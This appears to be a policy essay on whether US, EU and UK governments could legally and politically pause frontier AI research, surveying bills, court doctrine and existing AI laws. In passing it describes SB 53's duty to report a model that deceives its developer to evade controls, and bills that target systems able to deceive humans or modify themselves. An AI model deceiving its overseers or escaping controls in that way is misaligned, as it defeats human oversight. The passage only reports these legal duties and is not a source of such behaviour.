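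"Testing Theories of American Politics" put the views of middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups into one statistical model, and found that middle-income views hardly mattered to whether a policy was adopted. Going from the lowest to the highest level of middle-income support raised the estimated chance of adoption by about 3 percentage points, compared with about 76 points for the affluent and 56 for interest groups. Many readers concluded that the United States was an oligarchy.

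Later work weakened that conclusion. In *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017), J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans were on the same side on about 90 per cent of the questions. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent. Omar Bashir argued in *Testing Inferences about American Politics* (2015) that the model could fail to detect the influence of ordinary citizens even where it existed. When two groups' opinions are so similar, it is hard to use any model to work out which group influenced policy.

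Gilens and Page also found that American government favours the status quo, a finding that does not depend on that dispute and is more relevant to AI. Even when 80 per cent of the public wanted a change, it happened within four years only about 43 per cent of the time. Changes backed by slim majorities happened about 30 per cent of the time. At those rates, a pause with 63 per cent support would probably not be adopted, even without an AI lobby. These averages cover every kind of policy and end more than twenty years ago, so they are only a starting point for estimating a pause's chances.

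*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), by Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, compares fights over corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. While voters ignored the subject, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians deferred to their expertise and left the details to committees in which business was well represented. Once voters began to care, politicians had a reason to overrule the managers, and lobbying became much less effective.

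AI became a prominent public issue in 2026, and Congress has begun to respond, though mostly to the part that draws the most public attention. Six days after the midterms, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that would also protect electricity customers from costs caused by data centres. The bill contains no limit on AI research. The rules that would determine how much a slowdown affects research, such as which models count as significantly more capable, still receive little public attention. Few voters will ever have an opinion on them, and the companies know far more about them than most legislators do.

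### The bills in Congress

Most federal bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so the new Democratic majority of 56 needs four Republican votes. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Trump would likely veto any real slowdown. In September, according to Austin, he threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow development.

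Committees cause delays long before a vote. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft that would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so they split it into 11 bills. The Science Committee approved the bills before it in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety rules for frontier models were in a separate measure, the FRONTIER Act, which went to another committee. Some Democrats have suggested a special committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

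| Bill | Sponsors | Main powers over developers | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Pause on advanced AI until a new agency exists | Introduced in September; due again in January |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Audits and incident reports; emergency orders to suspend development or use | Introduced in July; Trahan is rewriting it |
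| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu | Duty to be able to shut systems down; shutdown orders after certain catastrophes | Lieu plans to push it in the new Congress |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy | Safety plans, incident reports and fines; emergency power to stop a dangerous model | Outline only |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Khanna | Ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Planned |

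Only the Sanders-Casar and Khanna bills would slow research in ordinary times. The others mainly require developers to disclose more and let officials intervene in an emergency. Those are the bills with Republican sponsors or co-sponsors, except for the kill-switch bill, whose main champion is the Democrat Ted Lieu. The three sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published their outline on 19 November and are still asking experts for comments on the text (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so all of these proposals will have to start again in January.

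Even the more modest bills have trouble keeping support from both parties. After the midterms, Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act to leave stricter state laws in force and to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may go ahead without him. The changes should help the bill in a Democratic House, but it may lose the Republican votes it needs in the Senate.

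### California's veto and what followed

California shows how far a bill can get in a legislature with one dominant party and no 60-vote rule. In August 2024 both houses passed State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued them if they caused serious harm. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did several Democratic members of Congress from California. Musk supported it, and Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

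Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued that a rule based on a model's size could give the public false confidence, since smaller models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. Critics blamed industry pressure for the veto. The two explanations are hard to separate because the companies had made similar arguments.

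Newsom then asked a group of experts, led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and two colleagues, what the state should do instead. In June 2025 they recommended transparency, outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener put much of this into SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. The law is mainly about disclosure and leaves out the shutdown requirement. Wiener has since won a seat in Congress with help from Public First.

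### The fight over state laws

The AI industry lost its biggest open vote on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from the federal budget bill. Republicans had added the moratorium to that bill, which could pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of 60 votes. State attorneys general, Republican governors and child-safety groups objected. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts the vote among the industry's setbacks.

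The margin exaggerates the opposition, because a compromise between Republican senators had just collapsed and few wanted to defend a clause that was bound to fail. Still, the vote shows that AI companies and their allies can lose in Congress when a dispute is public and cuts across party lines. The clause's opponents also had an easier task than supporters of a slowdown, because they only had to remove the clause to keep the law as it was, and the bias toward the status quo helped them.

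Supporters of preemption soon tried other approaches. By November 2025, Republican lawmakers were again looking for a way to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement that treats some state AI rules as already overridden.

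xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI Act, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that EPIC regretted the loss of important safety and testing requirements. Ten months earlier, the Senate had voted almost unanimously against the opponents of state regulation, but they then got much of what they wanted in Colorado through lawsuits that most voters never heard of.

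Congress is now debating whether a federal AI law should be a ceiling, which states could not exceed, or a floor, which would override only weaker state rules. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have overridden state laws on how developers build models, for a period of three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) describes a debate on the issue. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, wants one national standard because he says conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small companies. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, replies that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The choice affects the prospects for a slowdown because states may act before Congress does. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in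 November, and a ceiling could stop those states from adopting anything stricter than Congress will accept.

### A citizens' assembly on the pace of AI

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Audrey Tang, propose bypassing legislatures and AI companies with a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of both the companies and national governments. Organizers of such assemblies usually choose ordinary people by lot, give them time to hear experts and opponents, and ask them for a joint recommendation. An assembly could show what people want better than a poll, because members would have to consider the downsides of a slowdown and the risk from China before deciding.

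Landemore and Tang's main argument is about trust between rivals. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, though each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will take the hare.

Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 4 to each of two countries, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a country thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to it on average, which is more than 3 only when *p* is above three-quarters. Each side therefore needs good evidence that the other will keep its word. Landemore and Tang think outside evaluators could supply some of that evidence, but not while the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves. The assembly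 would be another source of evidence that all sides could believe.

The comparison never favors slowing down if a government values winning more than a joint slowdown. If racing while the rival slows down is worth 5 instead of 3, and the other values stay the same, racing has the higher expected payoff at every value of *p*, however much the government trusts its rival. Some officials talk as if they were in that position. Austin quotes an official at the Federal Trade Commission as saying that "we need to win this SI race absolutely", using the administration's abbreviation for superintelligence.

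Another objection is that members of an assembly have no mandate, since nobody elected them and nobody can vote them out. The organisers also have a good deal of influence over the result because they choose the experts who brief the members. A fair lottery in China would need the cooperation of the government, which the assembly is supposed to be independent of.

Earlier citizens' assemblies have mattered when elected governments acted on their proposals. Ireland's parliament set up an assembly in 2016 that recommended legal abortion, and a referendum approved the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–20 climate convention "without filter", but his government and parliament weakened or dropped many of them. A global assembly would have no parliament to turn its verdict into law. It would also have to work fast. The French convention took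 about nine months, and Amodei's September warning about swarms of AI agents gave a timeframe of only six to twelve months.

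## What constitutions allow a government to stop

A government needs legal authority to order a slowdown in AI research. In the United States, that authority depends on whether the federal government or a state is acting, which branch issues the order, and whether the order violates anyone's rights. Several of the most ambitious orders that the Supreme Court has struck down failed because a president or an agency had acted without Congress, though public argument tends to focus on rights, especially free speech. Congress could almost certainly ban large training runs, but a president acting alone probably could not.

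### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House (H.R. 10538) the next day, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The bill is unlikely to become law under Trump, but it is a useful test case because it combines a pause, a ban, a licensing system and criminal penalties.

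Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause and the licensing rules would apply to "advanced" AI systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. This threshold is a tenth of California's. A hundred thousand chips of the kind described earlier would reach it in about three days, and OpenAI's GPT-4 probably passed it in 2022. The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year.

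The pause would begin immediately and last until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Until then, according to The Standard, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not yet on the market. Customers could apparently keep using existing models.

Under the licensing system that would follow, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, Stan writes. It would also have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before publicly releasing a model, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled.

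The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and systems with what it calls "precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Company decision-makers and others who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Other people could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry, and companies could forfeit assets, intellectual property and their permission to operate. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the sponsors call the punishment for companies a "corporate death penalty" and liken the prison term to existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

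### Federal and state power

Congress has only the powers the Constitution gives it. The most useful one for slowing AI research is the power to regulate commerce among the states and with foreign countries, which the Supreme Court reads broadly. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court let Congress forbid patients in California to grow marijuana at home for their own medical use, because all such home growing combined could affect the national market. But in *United States v. Lopez* (1995), it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun there was not an economic activity.

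Congress's power over commerce covers frontier training much more easily than home-grown marijuana. A developer buys huge amounts of chips and electricity, usually to make a product for customers around the world. Congress could probably regulate even a model that never left the company, since the patients in *Raich* were not selling anything either. Drafters can also write the connection with commerce into the law, as in the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require federal testing of advanced models and applies its deployment ban to interstate or foreign commerce. The fines would be at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

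US states have a general authority to protect health and safety without a specific grant of power in the Constitution, though federal law can preempt theirs. Even where Congress has not legislated, the Supreme Court's dormant Commerce Clause doctrine bars states from discriminating against interstate trade or burdening it too heavily.

### What a president can do without Congress

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Supreme Court ruled against him by 6 to 3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, often called the Steel Seizure case. Lawyers still use the three categories that Justice Robert Jackson set out in his concurring opinion:

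1. A president who acts with permission from Congress has the most authority, because he combines his own powers with those Congress has given him.
2. If Congress has neither given nor refused permission, the president's authority is uncertain and may depend on the circumstances.
3. A president who acts against the will of Congress has the least authority, and can win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot take away.

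Jackson put the seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other ways to handle such disputes and had rejected a seizure power in 1947. The same order would have been in the first category if Congress had authorized it.

Presidents therefore look for an existing statute that might cover what they want to do. The major questions doctrine makes this harder, because the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before the executive branch claims a power of vast economic or political significance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court ruled that a little-used part of the Clean Air Act did not let the Environmental Protection Agency push the country's electricity generation away from coal. A judge would probably be just as sceptical of an agency that claimed a general consumer protection law let it halt frontier AI research.

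Declaring an emergency only lets the president use powers that Congress has already granted by statute. Trump declared several emergencies in 2025 and imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president "regulate" imports in response to a foreign threat. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that the act does not authorise tariffs.

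The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. The three liberal justices thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. No majority therefore supported using the doctrine against a president's emergency powers.

The ruling is of limited help to an AI developer because it concerned a power to tax imports. The 1977 act also expressly lets a president block or prohibit transactions, which is closer to an order to stop. But it covers only transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, and the threat must come largely from abroad. A government lawyer could point to a developer's foreign shareholders. Using their shares to justify halting research inside the United States, over a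 danger created there, would require a very broad reading of the statute.

A president who lacks the statutory power to compel developers can still ask them to cooperate. In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Standard reports that Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. That order binds the executive branch, but Congress could still require licences, and a later president could revoke the order.

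### Agencies and their heads

For forty years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the law means. An AI regulator relying on an old, vague statute is therefore more likely to lose in court.

Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion, as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would by letting the secretary change the compute threshold. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court confirmed that such delegation is lawful if Congress gives the agency an adequate principle to follow. A new statute that sets a numerical threshold, states its purpose and names the responsible official would be much safer from legal challenge than an old statute with a broad term that could be read to cover AI.

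Another line of cases concerns when a president can fire regulators. *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) let Congress bar presidents from firing members of some independent commissions without a good reason. The Court has narrowed that protection since 2020. In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, it allowed Trump to keep members of two federal labour boards out of office while they challenged their dismissal. That December, it heard argument in *Trump v. Slaughter* on whether to overrule the 1935 decision.

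The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act avoids this dispute by creating a cabinet department, whose secretary the president could dismiss at any time. But a president who opposed the pause could appoint a secretary who agreed, have the department adopt weak rules and then declare it fully staffed. If he left the department empty, the pause would legally continue, but he would control the prosecutors who enforced it.

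### Speech, property and fair procedure

The First Amendment protects speech, and courts have long disagreed about how far that protection covers computer code. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program that the government treated as a restricted export. A federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) that his source code was expression and that he did not need a licence to publish it. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its export rules and the court never issued a new decision, so the 1999 ruling is not a binding precedent.

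*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still a precedent in four midwestern and southern states. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also reasoned that code makes a computer do things, so the government may regulate what code does under a more lenient test than it would face for banning a book.

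The case for protecting model weights as speech is weaker than the case for protecting source code, because weights are billions of numbers that almost nobody can read as an explanation, although researchers exchange and study them. A developer could also argue that training is part of speaking, since it creates a system that produces text. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech. The government would answer that a limit on computation applies regardless of what a model later writes, much as a limit on a printing plant's electricity applies regardless of what the plant prints.

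In *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025), the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but accepted that Congress was mainly worried about China collecting data on 170 million American users. Congress would have a similar defence for a compute threshold adopted to prevent cyberattacks or loss of control. Its defence would be much weaker if legislators said they wanted to stop models from expressing certain opinions.

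The Fifth Amendment separately requires the government to pay fair compensation if it takes private property for public use. The government usually owes nothing for regulating how owners use their property, even at great cost to them, but a court can find that a regulation goes far enough to count as a taking. Judges consider how much the owner loses, what investors could reasonably have expected and what kind of action the government took. AI investors would have trouble claiming that they didn't expect regulation, because the heads of AI companies had publicly asked for it.

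Due process requires fair notice of what the law prohibits and, usually, a hearing before the government takes away liberty or property. The hearing can come afterwards in an emergency. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop dangerous mining immediately, because the mine owners could challenge the order promptly. A similar law could let an agency stop a training run.

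Fair notice is a bigger problem for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. A developer can count operations, but it's much harder to know whether a system exceeds human abilities in "most domains", since the answer depends on which people and tasks are used for comparison. An earlier summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, had an even broader definition, covering systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some people would say that models already on sale meet that definition. The recklessness requirement for the prison term makes the ban less vulnerable to a fair notice challenge, and detailed rules from the department before anyone faced prosecution would also help. The compute threshold is a cruder measure of danger than the definition of superintelligence, but it would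 be easier to defend in a criminal court.

### Five possible orders

The same goal can be lawful or unlawful depending on how the government pursues it.

| Order | Legal footing in the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Congress bans large training runs | Firm | Untested speech claims |
| Congress bans publication of certain research | Contested, and weak for most scientific papers | Strong protection against censorship before publication |
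| A president orders a pause alone | Weak without a clear statute | Lack of permission from Congress |
| A state orders a shutdown | Contested, but stronger inside the state | Federal preemption and effects on other states |
| The federal government seizes a data centre | Firm if Congress authorises it and pays | Cost, or lack of authority if the president acts alone |

**Congress could ban large training runs** under its commerce power. The major questions doctrine would not be an obstacle, because Congress can set the threshold itself. A pause would probably not require compensation. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A pause with no end date would be more vulnerable to a takings claim than one with a deadline, but a court would still weigh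 the public danger against the owners' losses. The same powers would support the milder waiting period that Amodei proposed in November.

Even a constitutional ban on large training runs could stop very little if the president chose not to enforce it. When TikTok's owner did not sell the app by the deadline, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law that the Supreme Court had just upheld. The app stayed available for about a year until a sale went through. Outsiders can rarely force a president to prosecute. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court rejected an attempt by two states to make the federal government arrest more immigrants.

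If Congress banned publication of certain research, the First Amendment would be a much bigger obstacle, because the government would be suppressing information for its content. The closest precedent is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had put the article together from public sources and interviews, but the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen.

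Six months later a newspaper printed similar information, and the government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled. The magazine then published the article. The case shows that one judge was willing to stop publication when the subject was a hydrogen bomb, but not whether a higher court would have agreed. It also shows that an injunction achieves little once others have worked out the secret.

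The government would find it harder to block a paper on training models more efficiently than to block Morland's article, because most of the paper's readers would use it lawfully and any catastrophe would require many further steps by someone else. It would have a better case against instructions for building a specific biological weapon. It might also use the theory in *Junger* to restrict the release of dangerous model weights, by regulating what the weights can do while leaving scientists free to discuss them. Frontier developers already keep many of their methods secret, so a ban on publication would mainly affect universities and companies that release open models.

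A president who ordered a pause alone would be in the same legal position as Truman when he seized the steel mills, unless a statute clearly allowed the order. Congress's silence on AI would be a poor basis for halting the main business of several of the country's most valuable companies, though a president could argue that it puts the order in Jackson's second category. Congress has not yet rejected a presidential power to pause AI the way it rejected a seizure power in 1947, and courts usually read little into bills that merely failed to pass.

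A president would have a better argument during an actual attack. In the *Prize Cases* (1863), the Supreme Court upheld the blockade of southern ports that Lincoln had ordered before Congress met. It reasoned that a president must be able to respond to war when it comes. An order to disconnect a swarm of AI agents that was disabling power stations would resemble that blockade more than a six-month halt to all frontier training would.

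Even an unlawful order can have an effect while judges consider it. Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks, and Trump collected his emergency tariffs for about a year. A developer that obeyed an order for a few months would lose that time even if it later won in court. But it could ask a judge to suspend the order within days, and it would have a good chance of succeeding if the government had no clear statute to cite.

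**A state orders a shutdown.** A governor also needs authority from the state's constitution or legislature, so California would need a new law to carry out its recommendations for emergency shutdowns. With such a law, California could probably stop a dangerous model from running in the state or block its sale to residents. The best support is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even though farmers in other states raise nearly all the pork that Californians eat.

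California would have more difficulty ordering a San Francisco company to stop a training run in Texas. California's courts have jurisdiction over the company, but the activity is in another state, whose government may want it to continue. States already disagree about restricting private computing, and Montana passed a law in 2025 that limits its own government's power to do so. The Justice Department could also argue that a shutdown interferes with national policy towards China. No federal statute now overrides state AI laws in general, and an executive order cannot do so on its own, but Congress could override a state's shutdown power by including one clause in a federal statute.

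Congress can authorise the federal government to seize a data centre for public use if the government pays for it. Under *Youngstown*, a president needs a statute to do this, and an existing one such as the Defense Production Act may not go far enough. A large AI data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars, so the compensation alone might discourage a government from seizing one.

Two US cases about wartime orders show why it would be cheaper for a government to order the owner to switch the machines off than to seize them. The government took over a coal mine in 1943 to prevent a strike, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court made it compensate the mine's owner. The government had also ordered gold mines to close in 1942, hoping that the miners would move to more urgent work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that it owed the gold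 companies nothing because it had never taken possession of their mines.

Forfeiture, which the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act includes, needs no compensation because it punishes an offence. However, the Eighth Amendment limits it by prohibiting excessive fines. In *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998), the Court struck down the forfeiture of $357,144 from a traveller who had failed to report taking the cash out of the country. That ruling would probably be little help to a company that deliberately trained an illegal model, but a company that lost a data centre for filing a form late might win.

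### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU, like Congress, has only the powers it has been given, in its case by treaties among its members. Its main power over AI, and the chief legal basis for its AI Act, is the power to harmonise national rules so that the internal market works. The EU's Court of Justice has enforced the limits of that power. In 2000 it annulled a ban on most tobacco advertising because parts of the ban, such as the rules on posters, did not help trade between member states. But in 2004 it upheld a complete ban on a type of oral tobacco because member states had begun to adopt different rules for it.

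By that reasoning the EU could ban the sale of a dangerous model, especially if national governments were starting to pass conflicting laws. Its power to ban training a model that never leaves the company is less certain, because the EU would have to show how the ban helped the market. It could argue that developers would otherwise move to whichever member state had the weakest rules. Member states remain responsible for their own national security, so some might insist on making that decision themselves.

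The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights is more explicit about research than the US Constitution. Article 13 protects scientific research, and Article 16 protects the freedom to conduct a business. The EU can limit both rights by law if the limit leaves their essence intact and is proportionate to a legitimate aim. A temporary pause on the largest training runs, with exceptions for safety work, would be easier to defend than a permanent ban on a whole field of study.

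The United Kingdom has the fewest legal obstacles. Its Parliament is sovereign, so it can pass any law and no court can strike that law down. Judges can declare an act incompatible with human rights, but the act remains in force unless Parliament changes it. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that a British bill seeks to ban superintelligent AI. If Parliament passed such a bill, a developer could challenge how ministers applied the ban but could not have the ban itself overturned.

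British ministers acting alone face limits much like a president's. During the First World War, the government took over a London hotel for military use and refused to pay the compensation a statute provided, claiming that the Crown's ancient powers were enough. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled in 1920 that ministers had to follow the statute. Parliament, however, can take away a right to compensation even after the courts have upheld it. In 1964 the Lords held that the government owed Burmah Oil compensation for installations British forces had destroyed in 1942 to keep them from Japan. The next year Parliament retroactively abolished the right to that compensation, and the company got nothing from the ruling.

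## What regulators can already order under existing AI laws

The main AI laws in the EU and the American states do not let regulators stop a training run, though a legislature could grant that power. The EU can make a developer take a finished model off the EU market. California and New York can penalise a developer for hiding risks or accidents. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) found that Congress had created no general power to halt AI systems, and that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose.

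| Law | Who enforces it | Strongest measure | Stage it affects | What officials must show | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Withdrawal or recall of a model | After release | That the measure is "necessary and appropriate" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | State attorney general | Lawsuit for a penalty | Release, and some internal use | A missing disclosure, an unreported incident or a broken safety framework | $1 million per violation |
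| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | Lawsuit for a penalty | Release, and some internal use | Similar violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| California AI Transparency Act | State attorney general and local government lawyers | Lawsuit to make a customer stop using a licensed system | Use after release | Removal of the system's ability to label its output as AI-made | $5,000 per violation per day for the provider |

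### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks and include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers have had to follow these rules since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, handles most of the enforcement.

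The law places its strictest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", and it presumes that risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan large training runs well in advance, so the Commission may learn of one before it ends. This partly solves the circular problem that Kwon and Casper described, because the company has to identify itself first.

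If the Commission suspects a problem, it has four main powers:

1. It can ask the developer for its technical documentation and anything else it needs to check compliance. A panel of independent scientists can also prompt a request, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*.
2. It can evaluate the model, using outside experts if it wants, and ask for access through a programming interface or to the source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.
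3. It can request that the developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*.
4. It can fine a developer that refuses any of these requests or breaks the rules in some other way.

The third power is worded as a request, but the fine for refusing makes it close to an order. A company with worldwide sales of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with sales below €500 million.

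Before the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk, an evaluation must have given it "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the article requires only that a withdrawal, which is much harsher, be necessary and appropriate. Officials would still be unwise to act on a hunch, because a developer can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which would ask whether a milder measure could have dealt with the danger.

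These powers are of little use against a training run because the AI Act excludes research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market or into service. The Commission could warn a developer that it would keep the finished model out of Europe. A company that expected large European sales might then change its plans, but it could also finish the run and sell the model elsewhere. The Commission has a better, though untested, argument for intervening when a developer continues to train a model that is already on sale, because the exclusion covers only work done before release.

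The code of practice for these models goes further, but it is voluntary. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Perez objects that the developer decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the Commission disagrees, it must use its powers under the Act, which mainly concern released models.

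### What California and New York can do

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have passed its compute threshold and take in more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority that can respond.

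Some of these duties apply before release. For example, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This could happen while only the company's staff were using the model, so California officials might learn of a dangerous model before the public did. However, SB 53 gives them no power to order the company to switch it off. Perez points out that neither California's law nor New York's sets out what the office that receives a report should do with it, or ensures that the office has the expertise to respond.

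SB 53 makes some voluntary promises enforceable, because the attorney general can sue a large developer for breaking its published framework. According to Perez, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework commits the company to stop developing a model that reaches the framework's "Critical" capability level until the company has specified suitable safeguards. A developer that made such a promise in its SB 53 framework and then kept training the model could face a penalty.

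This is the closest California's law comes to regulating training runs, and it's a weak control. The developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million, less than one per cent of the hundreds of millions of dollars that a leading model costs to develop. Bad publicity or angry investors would probably worry the company more.

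The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though not from training one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law closely follows SB 53 and has no such prohibition. Developers will generally have 72 hours to report a serious incident to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

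Perez considers a labelling rule the closest thing in American AI law to a requirement to stop using a system. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain AI systems to mark their output as AI-made. If a customer with a licence changes the system so that it can no longer do this, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out. That customer must then stop using the system, but everyone else can continue.

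Under California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the attorney general would designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get a defence against some lawsuits over harm. Certification was voluntary, so a developer without it could have continued to train and sell models. Perez does not list SB 813 or Illinois's SB 315 among the instruments he surveyed, so his count is not evidence about the details of either bill.

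### Executive Order 14409 and the White House accord

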